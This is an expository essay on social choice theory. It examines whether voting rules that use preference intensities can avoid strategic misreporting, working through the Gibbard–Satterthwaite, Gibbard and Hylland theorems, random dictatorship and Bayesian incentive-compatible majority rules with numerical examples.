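# Do preference intensities help social choice rules escape the incentive impossibilities?

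## Rankings, intensities and the incentive to misreport

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. It goes back to the eighteenth century, when two Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, defended rival ways of counting votes. It took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked which conditions any method of combining preferences could satisfy. Its central object is the social choice rule, a function that determines what the group adopts for every combination of reports the voters might submit. The options are called alternatives, and they may be candidates for an office, sites for a hospital or tax rates. There are m alternatives and n voters.

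Voters submit a full or partial ranking of the alternatives under most rules in everyday use. Under these rules, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by submitting a false ranking. Rankings also omit how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to another, which raises the question of whether rules that use this information are any less open to false reports.

### Rankings and utilities

A ranking lists the alternatives from best to worst but does not measure the gaps between them. The size of these gaps is the voter's intensity of preference, which utility numbers express. For example, voters with utilities of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) for A, B and C have the same ranking, but the first likes B almost as much as A, while the second likes B only slightly more than C.

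The numbers get their meaning from choices under risk. A lottery assigns each alternative a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A voter's expected utility from a lottery is the sum of each alternative's utility multiplied by its probability. For a voter with utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has an expected utility of 0.6. B's utility of 0.6 therefore means that the voter is indifferent between this lottery and getting B for certain. *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (Zeckhauser, 1973) and *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) both use utilities in this sense and assume that voters maximise expected utility.

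A voter's choices among lotteries don't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. Utilities of (50, 38, 20) describe the same voter as (1, 0.6, 0), just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature. Zeckhauser therefore normalises, giving each voter's best alternative the value 1 and the worst the value 0. This is convenient, but it puts a voter with a great deal at stake on the same 0 to 1 scale as a voter with almost nothing at stake.

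The outcome of an ordinal rule depends only on the reported rankings. Plurality rule, under which the alternative with the most first places wins, is ordinal. So is the Borda count, which with four alternatives gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. Borda points don't measure intensities, because the gap between first and second place is always one point, however strongly the voter prefers the first. The outcome of a cardinal rule can also depend on the reported intensities. In score voting, the simplest example, each voter gives every alternative a number from 0 to 1, and the alternative with the highest total wins. If all voters report their normalised utilities honestly, score voting selects the alternative with the greatest utilitarian welfare, meaning the largest sum of these utilities.

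### Two standards of honesty

A rule is strategy-proof if honest reporting is best for every voter, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof because a vote for the alternative you like less can only help it win. Random dictatorship, which picks one voter by a lottery with fixed chances and selects that voter's favourite, is strategy-proof for any number of alternatives. Zeckhauser shows why. If each of n voters is equally likely to be picked, a voter who names B instead of the favourite A moves a probability of 1/n from A to B. This changes the voter's expected utility by (1/n)(u(B) − u(A)), which is negative. The chances of every other alternative stay the same, so nothing offsets the loss.

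The weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honest reporting be best on average, given a voter's beliefs about the others' preferences and assuming the others are honest. Suppose a lie would raise a voter's utility by 0.4 in one case out of four and lower it by 0.2 in the other three. On average the lie lowers the voter's utility by 0.05, so it doesn't violate Bayesian incentive compatibility, but the one favourable case violates strategy-proofness. *Strategyproof Mechanisms*, an introductory essay on the subject, names these two as the most common forms of the honesty requirement.

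The Borda count is not strategy-proof, as this relabelled example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows. Voter 1 ranks four alternatives A, B, C, D. Six voters rank them B, C, D, A, and eight rank them C, B, A, D. If everyone votes honestly, C wins with 52 points to B's 51. If voter 1 instead submits the ranking B, A, D, C, then B wins with 52 points to C's 51. Voter 1 gets a second choice instead of a third by ranking C last, below D, which voter 1 likes less than C.

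### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

One might blame the Borda count and look for a better ordinal rule. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in a paper of 1975, proved independently that the search is hopeless. Their theorem runs:

*Let a rule accept every possible combination of rankings, make no use of chance and always select exactly one alternative, and let at least three alternatives be possible winners. If the rule is strategy-proof, then it has a dictator: one voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.*

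The theorem applies only when at least three alternatives can win, however many are on the ballot. A rule with ten names on the ballot, of which only two can ever win, is outside the theorem. Many authors instead assume unanimity, the condition that an alternative which every voter ranks first wins with certainty. Unanimity makes every alternative a possible winner, so the condition on winners holds whenever m is at least three. A rule is open to manipulation if there is even one combination of rankings at which a single voter gains from a lie, regardless of how often such combinations arise.

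The impossibility depends on each of these conditions. With two possible winners, majority voting is strategy-proof and has no dictator. The same is true of some rules when only certain rankings can occur. For example, if the alternatives are tax rates, and every voter likes a rate less the further it lies from his or her ideal in either direction, then choosing the median of the ideal rates gives nobody a reason to lie. If the rule can use chance, random dictatorship is also strategy-proof. Allowing ties is less clearly a way out. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate such a rule until the method of breaking ties is settled, and breaking them by lot makes the outcome a lottery. Researchers have tried many ways around the impossibility over fifty years. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) reports that those that do not restrict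 the voters' preferences have mostly led to stronger impossibility theorems.

### Why intensities look like a way out

The theorem as stated is about rankings, which are a poor basis for some decisions even when everyone is honest. Suppose that 51 voters prefer A to B by 0.1 and 49 voters prefer B to A by 1, all on one common scale. Majority voting selects A, for a total gain of 5.1 to the winners and a total loss of 49 to the losers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that, with two alternatives, a weighted majority vote maximises total utility if each voter's weight is proportional to the difference in utility the alternatives would give that voter.

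With three alternatives, ignoring intensity can hurt everybody. Zeckhauser takes two voters with utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 1) for A, B and C. Random dictatorship selects A or C with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 to each voter. Both prefer B, which is worth 0.9 to each. If B were worth only 0.1 to each, their rankings would be the same, but both would prefer the lottery. An ordinal rule must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot give the voters the option they both prefer in each case.

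Economists compare whole rules in the same way as single outcomes. A rule is ex ante efficient if no other rule would raise some voter's expected utility, calculated before preferences are known, without lowering anyone else's. Random dictatorship is not ex ante efficient whenever Zeckhauser's first situation has some chance of arising. Switching the outcome to B in that situation, and changing nothing else, would raise both voters' expected utility.

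Intensities have a second attraction, which comes from Arrow's theorem. Arrow considered methods that turn the voters' rankings into a collective ranking. With three or more alternatives, no such method meets five conditions together:

1. It accepts every combination of rankings.
2. It always yields a complete collective ranking without cycles.
3. It places one alternative above another whenever every voter does.
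4. Its ordering of any two alternatives depends only on how the voters order those two.
5. No single voter dictates the result.

Pairwise majority voting violates the second condition. If three voters rank the alternatives A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Total scores cannot produce such a cycle, and the order of A and B by total score depends only on the scores of A and B. Arrow's theorem does not cover score ballots because they contain more than rankings. However, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds with utility numbers if they cannot be compared between voters.

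Score ballots still leave the incentive problem unsolved. Arrow's question is how to combine preferences consistently once they are known. Zeckhauser separates this question from the incentive problem by first imagining a central authority that knows everyone's preferences accurately and could simply add up the utilities. He then supposes that the authority has only ballots, which voters fill in to suit their own interests. Adding up the numbers on the ballots is still a consistent procedure, but the voters now choose the numbers. Changing the type of ballot does not avoid the incentive theorem either, since Gibbard derived it from a wider result that covers ballots of any kind.

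### A worked example

Three voters use score voting to choose among A, B and C. Their true utilities, and the totals, are these:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total, all honest | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Total, voter 1 scores B at 0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

If all three voters are honest, B wins with 1.9. Voter 1 prefers A and can make it win by scoring B at 0 instead of 0.6, which lowers B's total to 1.3, below A's 1.7. Voter 1 gains 0.4 and voter 3 gains 0.1, but voter 2 loses 0.7, so true welfare falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Voter 2 cannot restore B's win, because scoring A at 0 would lower A's total only to 1.4, still ahead of B.

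Any score for B below 0.4 makes A win, so voter 1 can report their true ranking, with B still above C, and misstate only an intensity. On the rankings alone, A beats both B and C by two votes to one and also wins the Borda count. Honest scores improved on that result because they reflected how much voters 1 and 2 valued B, but one exaggerated ballot was enough to make A win again.

The group gets 1.7/1.9, or about 89%, of the best available welfare. A rule's welfare ratio is the lowest such share over all possible combinations of utilities, and its distortion is the inverse of that ratio.

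Voter 1 needed to know the other ballots to be sure of the gain. Suppose instead that voter 1 thinks the others are equally likely to have the utilities in the table or to have (0, 1, 0.3) and (0, 0.2, 1). In the new case honesty again makes B the winner, with 1.8 against 1.3 for C. Scoring B at 0 would now lower B's total to 1.2 and make C win, the worst outcome for voter 1. Over the two cases, this lie gives voter 1 an average utility of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for honesty. But if voter 1 scores B at 0.2, A wins in the first case and B in the second, for an average of 0.8. Uncertainty changes how much voter 1 should exaggerate but doesn't remove the incentive. Score voting is therefore not even Bayesian incentive compatible given these beliefs.

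### Four positions

Adding up reported utilities would be the obvious rule if voters were honest, but it gives them a reason to misreport. A designer who insists on honesty must look for a second-best rule, the one that yields the highest welfare among those that make honest reporting each voter's best strategy. This leaves open whether such a rule would use intensities. One view is that it would not, or not usefully, because any rule that makes good use of intensities also rewards exaggeration. A more moderate view is that intensities help a little, since lotteries, or good knowledge of how likely different preferences are, allow a rule to use some of the information without rewarding lies. Others hold that intensities help once voters must give something up to exaggerate, such as money or votes from a limited budget. Still others would judge a rule by the outcomes it produces when people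 vote strategically, not by whether it makes them exactly truthful. Lehtinen takes this view in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, arguing that strategic voting is beneficial by a utilitarian standard.

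## The case against: honesty that must hold whatever others do

A voting rule is strategy-proof if honest reporting is best for each voter whatever the others report, so its designer doesn't have to guess what voters know about each other. Börgers and Smith (2011) observe in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules* that societies often set up a voting rule long before anyone knows the circumstances of its use, so it seems wise not to build particular beliefs into it. But a strategy-proof rule that doesn't involve chance cannot use intensities at all, and one that does can use them only by giving up unanimity, a seemingly weak condition.

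### Rules without chance

Consider a strategy-proof rule that always selects a single alternative and never uses a lottery. Hold all other voters' reports fixed, and suppose the remaining voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C. The rule cannot select A when this voter reports utilities of (1, 0.2, 0) but B when the voter reports (1, 0.6, 0). Both utility functions put A above B, so a voter whose true utilities were (1, 0.6, 0) would report (1, 0.2, 0) to get A. The rule cannot do the reverse either, because a voter whose true utilities were (1, 0.2, 0) would then overstate B's utility to get A.

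In general, every strategy-proof rule without chance is ordinal, meaning that its winner depends only on the voters' rankings. Let u and u′ be two utility functions with the same strict ranking, and suppose that one voter's switch from u to u′ changes the winner while the other reports stay fixed. One winner stands higher in the shared ranking, so a voter whose honest report leads to the lower one would submit the other report instead. Strategy-proofness excludes this, so the two winners must be the same. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives this argument in a footnote. If the voters' utility reports change one voter at a time and every ranking is kept as it was, the winner stays the same at each step, so it depends only on the rankings.

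Score voting fails this test in the worked example above, where voter 1 changed the winner from B to A by lowering B's score without changing the ranking. No other way of adding, averaging or weighting the scores does better, because if such a change can affect the result, some voter will have a reason to make it. A cardinal rule that passes the test must therefore depend only on rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies, so the rule has a dictator if voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win.

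Because the proof compares two utility functions with the same ranking, it also works where voters can hold only some rankings, as in the earlier example of tax rates, where preferences are what economists call single-peaked. The proof rules out improving on the median rule by giving extra weight to voters who would suffer badly from a small departure from their ideal rate. Ehlers and colleagues also cite a 1983 result by Hervé Moulin that, under strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences, only the voters' ideal points can affect the outcome, not the rest of their rankings.

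Intensities can affect the outcome in one small case, when a voter is indifferent between A and B. A rule can then select A for one of this voter's utility functions and B for another with the same ranking, and the voter has no reason to lie. Other voters may still care which is selected.

### Ballots of any kind

Under many voting rules, voters do not report utilities. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many alternatives as they like, and the alternative with the most approvals wins. A voter with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C could honestly approve A alone or both A and B. When a voter has more than one honest ballot, it is unclear what it would mean for honesty to be best.

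Gibbard avoided this difficulty in 1973 by leaving honesty out of the theorem. He considered game forms, which specify the ballots each voter can cast and the winner for each combination of ballots, but attach no utilities to the outcomes. A ballot is dominant for a voter if it does at least as well as any other ballot, whatever the other voters do. A game form is straightforward if every voter has a dominant ballot for every possible ranking of the alternatives. Gibbard proved that a straightforward game form with at least three possible winners has a dictator, a voter who can make any of those alternatives win however the others vote.

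Under approval voting, a voter may have no dominant ballot. Suppose three voters choose among A, B and C, ties are broken alphabetically, and voter 1 ranks them A, B, C. If one of the others approves only B and the other only C, voter 1 should approve only A. This creates a three-way tie, which A wins, whereas approving B as well would make B win. But if one of the others approves B and C and the other only C, approving only A lets C win by two votes to one. Voter 1 should then approve both A and B, which ties B with C and makes B win. Voter 1's best ballot depends on how the others vote, although voter 1 never has to misstate a preference.

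The step from ballots back to rankings is short. Vlek, in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, writes it as

v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)),

where g is the game form, Pᵢ is voter i's ranking and σᵢ(Pᵢ) is a dominant ballot for a voter with that ranking. The function v is an ordinal rule. It is also strategy-proof, because a false ranking would only produce another ballot that the voter could have cast anyway, and no such ballot beats the dominant one. A straightforward way of voting with scores, grades or approvals would therefore yield a strategy-proof ordinal rule, and with three or more possible winners that rule would have a dictator.

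### Lotteries based on rankings

The short proof fails if the outcomes are lotteries, because two voters with the same ranking can then disagree about which outcome is better. As in Zeckhauser's example, one may prefer B for certain and the other an even chance of A or C. A rule could in principle offer each voter the option they prefer without giving either a reason to lie.

Gibbard began in 1977 with ordinal rules, which assign each alternative a probability using only voters' rankings. He required an honest ranking to be best for every utility function that fits it. Random dictatorship meets this requirement, and so does a rule that draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. Under this rule, a false ranking changes the outcome only if it reverses the two alternatives drawn and swings the vote, and then the voter gets the one they like less. A rule that chooses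 between these two rules by coin toss is also strategy-proof.

Gibbard showed that all strategy-proof ordinal rules resemble these examples:

*If an ordinal rule that assigns probabilities to the alternatives is strategy-proof, it is a probability mixture of rules, each of which is either unilateral or duple.*

A unilateral rule depends only on the ranking of one fixed voter. It might give that voter's first choice a two-thirds chance of winning and the second choice a one-third chance. A duple rule can only choose between two alternatives fixed in advance.

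Much of the proof concerns what happens when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives. Suppose a voter changes the ranking A, B, C, D to A, C, B, D. If the swap raised the combined chance of A, B and C, a voter with the first ranking who valued all three at nearly 1 and D at 0 would gain by dishonestly submitting the second. If the swap lowered their combined chance, a similar voter with the second ranking would submit the first. The combined chance must therefore stay the same, and so must D's. By the same reasoning, A's chance cannot change either. Probability can move only between B and C, and C's chance cannot fall when C moves up. Gibbard built the decomposition into unilateral and duple rules from many such swaps.

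Unanimity then leaves only random dictatorships, in which each rule in the mixture selects one voter's favourite. Suppose the mixture includes a duple rule for A and B. When every voter ranks C first, this rule still selects A or B, so C does not win with certainty, which violates unanimity. The mixture can therefore contain only unilateral rules. Suppose one that depends only on voter 1 sometimes selects B when voter 1 ranks A first. Because it ignores the other voters, it would do the same if they all ranked A first too, which again violates unanimity. Each unilateral rule must therefore always select its voter's favourite.

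Gibbard, who credited the corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein, assumed that an alternative gets zero probability if there is another alternative that every voter ranks above it. The weaker assumption of unanimity is enough. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) states the theorem with unanimity and finds that random dictatorship remains the only possibility even if the lottery may select sets of alternatives.

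If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each of the n voters has a 1/n chance of being the one who decides the outcome. The result is then left to chance even when voters nearly all agree. If 999 of 1,000 voters rank A first and the other voter ranks B first, B still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, even if everyone else ranks it last.

### Hylland's theorem

Ranking ballots exclude intensities, so the 1977 theorem cannot show that intensities are useless. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, allowed any ballot with a finite number of options, such as scores in whole points from 0 to 100, and required that each voter have a dominant ballot whatever their utility function. The game forms that meet this requirement are again mixtures of unilateral and duple game forms.

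Utilities can take infinitely many values, however. Aanund Hylland of the University of Oslo dealt with this case in 1980, in a paper that remained unpublished. His theorem, for voters who each have a single favourite, is as follows:

*Let there be at least three alternatives, and let a rule assign probabilities to them on the basis of the voters' reported utilities. The rule is strategy-proof and satisfies unanimity if and only if it is a random dictatorship.*

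Random dictatorship uses only each voter's first choice and ignores both the intensities and the rest of the ranking. A designer who asks for full utility functions can therefore use no more information than a ballot naming one alternative would contain.

Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, explain why the cardinal case is much harder to prove. Under a strategy-proof ordinal rule, swapping two adjacent alternatives in a voter's ranking changes only the probabilities of those two. Under a cardinal rule, changing the utility of one alternative can change the probabilities of all of them. Suppose a rule has two options, B for certain or an even chance of A or C, and selects the one with the higher expected utility according to a single voter's report. Raising that voter's reported utility for B from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from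 (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0).

One useful regularity survives. Let w and v be two utility functions of the same voter that differ only in the utility of C, and let p(w) and p(v) be C's chance under each report. A voter with w must not gain by reporting v, and a voter with v must not gain by reporting w. Adding these two conditions gives

(v(C) − w(C)) × (p(v) − p(w)) ≥ 0.

Raising the utility of C therefore never lowers C's chance.

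Dutta and colleagues wanted a more transparent proof than Hylland's. They describe their approach using the smallest utility difference that voters can discern, η, which they let shrink towards zero. Suppose there are two voters, voter 1's favourite is A, and voter 2 values B at 1, A at 1 − η and every other alternative at 0.5 or less. Because the rule satisfies unanimity, voter 2 could make A certain by naming it as favourite, and so get 1 − η. Answering honestly must be worth at least that much. If the alternatives other than A and B have a combined chance of q, honesty is worth at most (1 − q) + 0.5q, or 1 − 0.5q, so q cannot exceed 2η. With η at 0.01, everything other than the two favourites has at most a 2% chance, and that chance vanishes as η approaches zero.

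In the limit, the rule gives voter 1's favourite some probability λ and voter 2's favourite the remaining 1 − λ. The next steps of the proof are meant to show that λ does not depend on the pair of favourites or on which voter is nearly indifferent.

The remaining step is to rule out a compromise. Suppose there are three alternatives, and C sometimes has a positive chance even though one voter's favourite is A and the other's is B. Raising C's utility for both voters cannot lower its chance, so C still has a positive chance c when both value it almost as highly as their favourites. Let a and b be the chances of A and B in that case.

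Suppose voter 1 actually values C at 1, A at almost 1 and B at 0, and faces the same voter 2 as before. If voter 1 reports honestly, C wins with probability λ and B wins otherwise, so voter 1's expected value is λ. If voter 1 instead reports A as the favourite and C as a close second, the expected value is about a + c. Strategy-proofness therefore requires λ ≥ a + c. By the same argument for voter 2, 1 − λ ≥ b + c. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ a + b + 2c. Since a + b + c = 1, the right side equals 1 + c, so c must be zero. Dutta and colleagues extend the result from two voters to any number by induction, treating two voters with identical reports as one.

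### A gap in the proof, and ties

This proof turned out to be incomplete. John Hegeman of Stanford University noticed that one step swaps the order of two limits without justification. The order can matter. For example, x/(x + y) tends to 0 if x goes to 0 first and to 1 if y does. The step was meant to show that λ does not depend on which voter is nearly indifferent, and the argument against compromises uses that result.

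Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008), in an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, repaired half of the step. They proved that one limit cannot exceed the other, but they needed a further assumption to prove the reverse. It is enough to assume that an alternative has no chance of being chosen if every voter ranks it last. Another sufficient assumption is that if all voters have the same top two alternatives, in either order, no other alternative has a chance of being chosen. They did not know whether either assumption was avoidable.

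The theorem holds despite the gap in this proof, because Hylland had already proved it by other means. Shasikanta Nandeibam later proved it independently, along lines similar to Hylland's. Dutta and colleagues describe both proofs as starting with groups of voters. Suppose that everyone in a group ranks A first, everyone else ranks B first, and all the remaining alternatives are unanimously worse than one of these two. A then wins with a probability that depends only on who is in the group. A group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and each member's probability becomes that voter's chance of being dictator.

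Hylland and Nandeibam also allowed voters to have several tied favourites. Strategy-proofness and unanimity then imply a weak random dictatorship, in which each voter still has a fixed share of the probability but the rule may divide it among that voter's favourites in any way. Not every such rule is strategy-proof. Suppose that voter 1 is indifferent between favourites A and B, and that the rule gives voter 1's share to whichever of the two voter 2 ranks lower. Voter 2 then has a reason to report A and B in reverse order.

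Gibbard had already noted that ties allow rules outside the 1977 classification. For example, a second voter might choose among a dictator's favourites when there are several. He did not regard this as an escape, because the rule must still behave like a mixture of unilateral and duple rules whenever nobody is indifferent. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to voters with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker form of strategy-proofness.

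### How much depends on near-ties

The proof by Dutta and colleagues relies on voters who are almost indifferent between their two best alternatives, and the theorem fails without them. Suppose each voter's utilities for any two alternatives are either equal or at least η apart. For two voters and three alternatives, Dutta and colleagues construct a strategy-proof rule that satisfies unanimity and gives a compromise some chance. The rule normally gives each voter's favourite a probability of one half. But if the third alternative is not unanimously worse than either favourite, and both voters value it at 0.5 or more, the rule moves an equal amount of probability from each favourite to this compromise.

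The compromise can have at most an η/(1 + η) chance of being chosen. Suppose η is 0.1, voter 1 values C at 1, A at 0.9 and B at 0, and voter 2 values B at 1, C at 0.6 and A at 0. If both are honest, C and B each have a 50% chance, which is worth 0.5 to voter 1. If voter 1 instead names A as favourite and C as a close second, C becomes the compromise. If the rule gave a compromise a 20% chance, A and B would have 40% each, and the lie would be worth 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56 to voter 1. Lying benefits voter 1 unless the compromise's chance is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. At η = 0.01, the limit is below 1%.

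This rule uses intensities, but only slightly. Dutta and colleagues also state that as η shrinks to zero, any sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship wherever it converges. Their argument relies on the proof with the gap, so it needs the same repair. They add that few rules of this kind seem to exist with four or more alternatives.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, examines what becomes possible when voters strongly prefer their favourites. One of Lederer's rules selects an alternative for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first. Otherwise it uses random dictatorship, choosing a voter at random with equal chances and selecting that voter's favourite. The rule is strategy-proof for voters whose utility gap between first and second choice is at least k times the gap between second and last.

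An example with three voters and k = 1 shows why. Suppose each voter has a different favourite and voter 1 has utilities of (1, b, 0) for A, B and C. Honesty gives voter 1 an expected utility of (1 + b)/3. Naming B, voter 2's favourite, would make B certain to win and give voter 1 a utility of b. Honesty is therefore at least as good when b is at most 0.5. The condition becomes more demanding as k grows, and at k = 10 voters must value their second choice at no more than 1/11.

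Lederer also proves a converse. If some voters may be close to indifferent between their two favourites, and the rule never selects an alternative that everyone ranks below another, then it cannot guarantee an alternative that ℓ of the n voters rank first a chance much above ℓ/n, its chance under uniform random dictatorship. Even when preferences are strong, a rule for four or more alternatives cannot both deter lies and always select an alternative that beats each of the others by majority when one exists. This holds even if all voters with the same ranking must have the same utility function.

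Lederer's rules are ordinal, so ballots need not record how intense voters' preferences are. Lederer instead makes an assumption about those intensities, and if it is wrong, some voters have a reason to lie.

### The price of random dictatorship

Dutta and colleagues criticise random dictatorship with an example that has 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives. Each voter has a different favourite, and everyone's second choice is the one remaining alternative, the compromise. If each voter values their favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0, the compromise would produce utilitarian welfare of 900. Random dictatorship never selects it, because nobody ranks it first. Whichever voter's favourite wins, that voter gets 1 and the other 999 get nothing, so welfare is 1 however the chances are divided.

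The rankings alone are enough to find the better outcome here, since everyone places the compromise second and the Borda count would select it. A rule that satisfies both strategy-proofness and unanimity can use neither this ordinal information nor the intensities.

Gibbard showed in 1977 that the loss can hurt everyone under any random dictatorship in which more than one voter has a chance. Suppose voter 1 has a 30% chance of being dictator and wants A, while all the others want C. Voter 1 values A at 1, B at 0.4 and C at 0, and the others value C at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0. The lottery is worth 0.3 to voter 1 and 0.7 to everyone else, so all of them would prefer B for certain. A similar example exists for any division of the chances. A strategy-proof ordinal rule that never produces a lottery everyone would exchange for another must have a single dictator. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected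 Utility* (Brandt, 2026) attributes the same conclusion for cardinal rules to Hylland.

Part of the loss comes from requiring that a voter's best report never depend on beliefs about the others. Börgers and Smith prove that, without this requirement, another procedure can improve on random dictatorship for two voters who each have some chance of being dictator. Whatever the voters believe, the procedure has an equilibrium in which neither expects to be worse off than under random dictatorship, and for some beliefs at least one expects to be better off. This gain is measured by the voters' own expectations. If total welfare is measured by their actual utilities instead, no procedure matches random dictatorship in every case and exceeds it in some.

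### The unanimity premise

Unanimity seems the least controversial premise of Hylland's theorem, but it constrains a rule even when voters have different favourites. It applies directly only when all voters share a favourite, which rarely happens in a large electorate, and it seems perverse to deny people an alternative that they all like best. In the proof by Dutta and colleagues, the two voters have different favourites, but either could make the other's favourite certain by reporting it as their own. Honesty must be at least as good for each voter as that option, which squeezes out every third alternative when a voter is nearly indifferent.

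Without unanimity, the theorem no longer applies. The rule described earlier, which gives one voter whichever they prefer of B for certain or an even chance of A or C, is strategy-proof and responds to intensity. It violates unanimity because A can never have more than an even chance, even if everyone ranks it first. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà present a large class of strategy-proof lottery rules for voters who maximise expected utility.

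## The case against: honesty that need only hold on average

One way around Hylland's theorem is to give up unanimity. Another is to weaken the honesty requirement to Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which a lie may benefit a voter in some cases but not on average.

This seems to leave room for intensities, even without lotteries. A strong report could help a voter's favourite against some combinations of the other ballots and harm it against others. The voter doesn't know which combination will arise, so exaggerating is a gamble. A designer who knew the voters' beliefs might be able to design the rule so that exaggerating would not benefit them on average.

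### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, only one number matters to a voter: v, the utility of B minus the utility of A. Its sign gives the voter's ranking and its size the intensity. Let P(r) be B's average chance of winning when the voter reports r and the others are honest. The voter's expected utility is then

u(A) + v × P(r).

A voter with v = 1 and a voter with v = 10 both want the report with the highest P(r). If P(10) were greater than P(1), the first voter would report 10, and if it were smaller, the second would report 1. P must therefore be the same for every positive report and, by the same reasoning, for every negative one. B's average chance can depend on which alternative the voter prefers, but not on how strongly. The argument assumes that P(r) does not depend on the voter's true v, which holds if the voters' preferences are statistically independent.

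The outcome itself can still depend on intensities. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) gives an example in which two voters each have a v of −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. B wins if both prefer it, a coin toss decides if their values add up to zero, and A wins otherwise. Intensity matters because values of 2 and −2 lead to a coin toss, while 2 and −1 lead to A. A voter who reports 2 faces another supporter of B half the time and a voter with −2 a quarter of the time, so B's average chance is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. Reporting 1 gives B the same average chance, with the coin toss happening against a voter with −1 instead, so a supporter of B gains nothing by exaggerating. The same holds for supporters of A.

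Nobody gains from using intensities either. If A's utility is set to zero, this rule yields an expected total utility of 0.75, the same as majority voting with ties settled by a coin toss. Always choosing the alternative with the greater total utility would yield 0.875 if both voters were honest. But under that rule a voter with v = 1 could raise B's chance from 5/8 to 7/8 by reporting 2.

The equality with majority voting follows from a general argument in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025). For any Bayesian incentive compatible rule, we can average the outcomes over all the intensities the voters might have, separately for each possible division of the voters into supporters of A and supporters of B. The resulting rule is ordinal and leaves each voter's average chances unchanged. Those chances determine expected utility, so expected welfare is unchanged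 too. With two alternatives and independent preferences, a designer therefore loses no expected welfare by asking only which alternative each voter prefers.

Lang and Mishra, in *Symmetric reduced-form voting*, obtain a related result for voters who are alike in advance. If a rule treats these voters equally, a lottery over two kinds of ordinal rule can produce the same average chances. Under one kind, an alternative needs a minimum number of supporters to win, and under the other it can win only if its supporters don't exceed a maximum number.

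### Which ordinal rule is best

Schmitz and Tröger assume that voters' preferences are independent, that every voter's utilities follow the same probability distribution, and that the two alternatives are equally likely to be preferred with any given intensity. They show that majority voting then yields the highest expected utility of all Bayesian incentive compatible rules that treat voters alike. The best rule in this setting is the one most likely to give a voter the alternative they prefer, and majority voting is that rule because a voter is more likely to be in the majority than in the minority.

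The threshold changes if the alternatives differ in advance. Suppose a reform's supporters gain 1 on average and its opponents lose 3. The best rule then adopts the reform only if more than three quarters of the voters support it, because three supporters balance one opponent.

Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, keep the assumption of independence but let voters differ. The best incentive compatible rule is then a weighted majority vote, in which each voter's weight reflects how much that voter can expect to gain from getting their preferred alternative. A person living beside a proposed road who typically has 10 at stake would outvote four others who typically have 2 at stake each, even on an occasion when the neighbour hardly cared about the outcome. The weights can therefore follow only average stakes, rather than actual stakes as in Brighouse and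 Fleurbaey's result, and the designer must know those averages beforehand because the ballots cannot reveal them.

Many constitutions rule out unequal weights, and then intensities can help after all. Azrieli and colleagues give an example with three voters. Two of them will each gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, and the third will gain or lose 1, with each voter's two outcomes equally likely. The best ordinal rule with equal votes requires unanimity, because a lone opponent may well be someone who would lose 100. All three voters favour the reform one time in eight, so expected welfare is (10 + 10 + 1)/8, or 2.625. A cardinal rule can also adopt the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which adds 19/8 and brings expected welfare to 5. To remove the incentive to lie, the rule also adopts the reform at two combinations of reports that honest voters never produce.

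Even here, the intensity a voter reports does not affect their average chance of getting the reform. A high-stakes voter gets it half the time after reporting a gain of any size and never after reporting a loss. The third voter gets it a quarter of the time whatever they report. The reported numbers help because the rule can use them to identify which voters have high stakes in general. A rule that openly let the two high-stakes voters decide, and required both to agree, would also yield 5. Azrieli and colleagues prove that such an improvement is possible for three or more voters, but not for two. They also note that the incentives are sensitive to the exact probabilities, which everyone must know.

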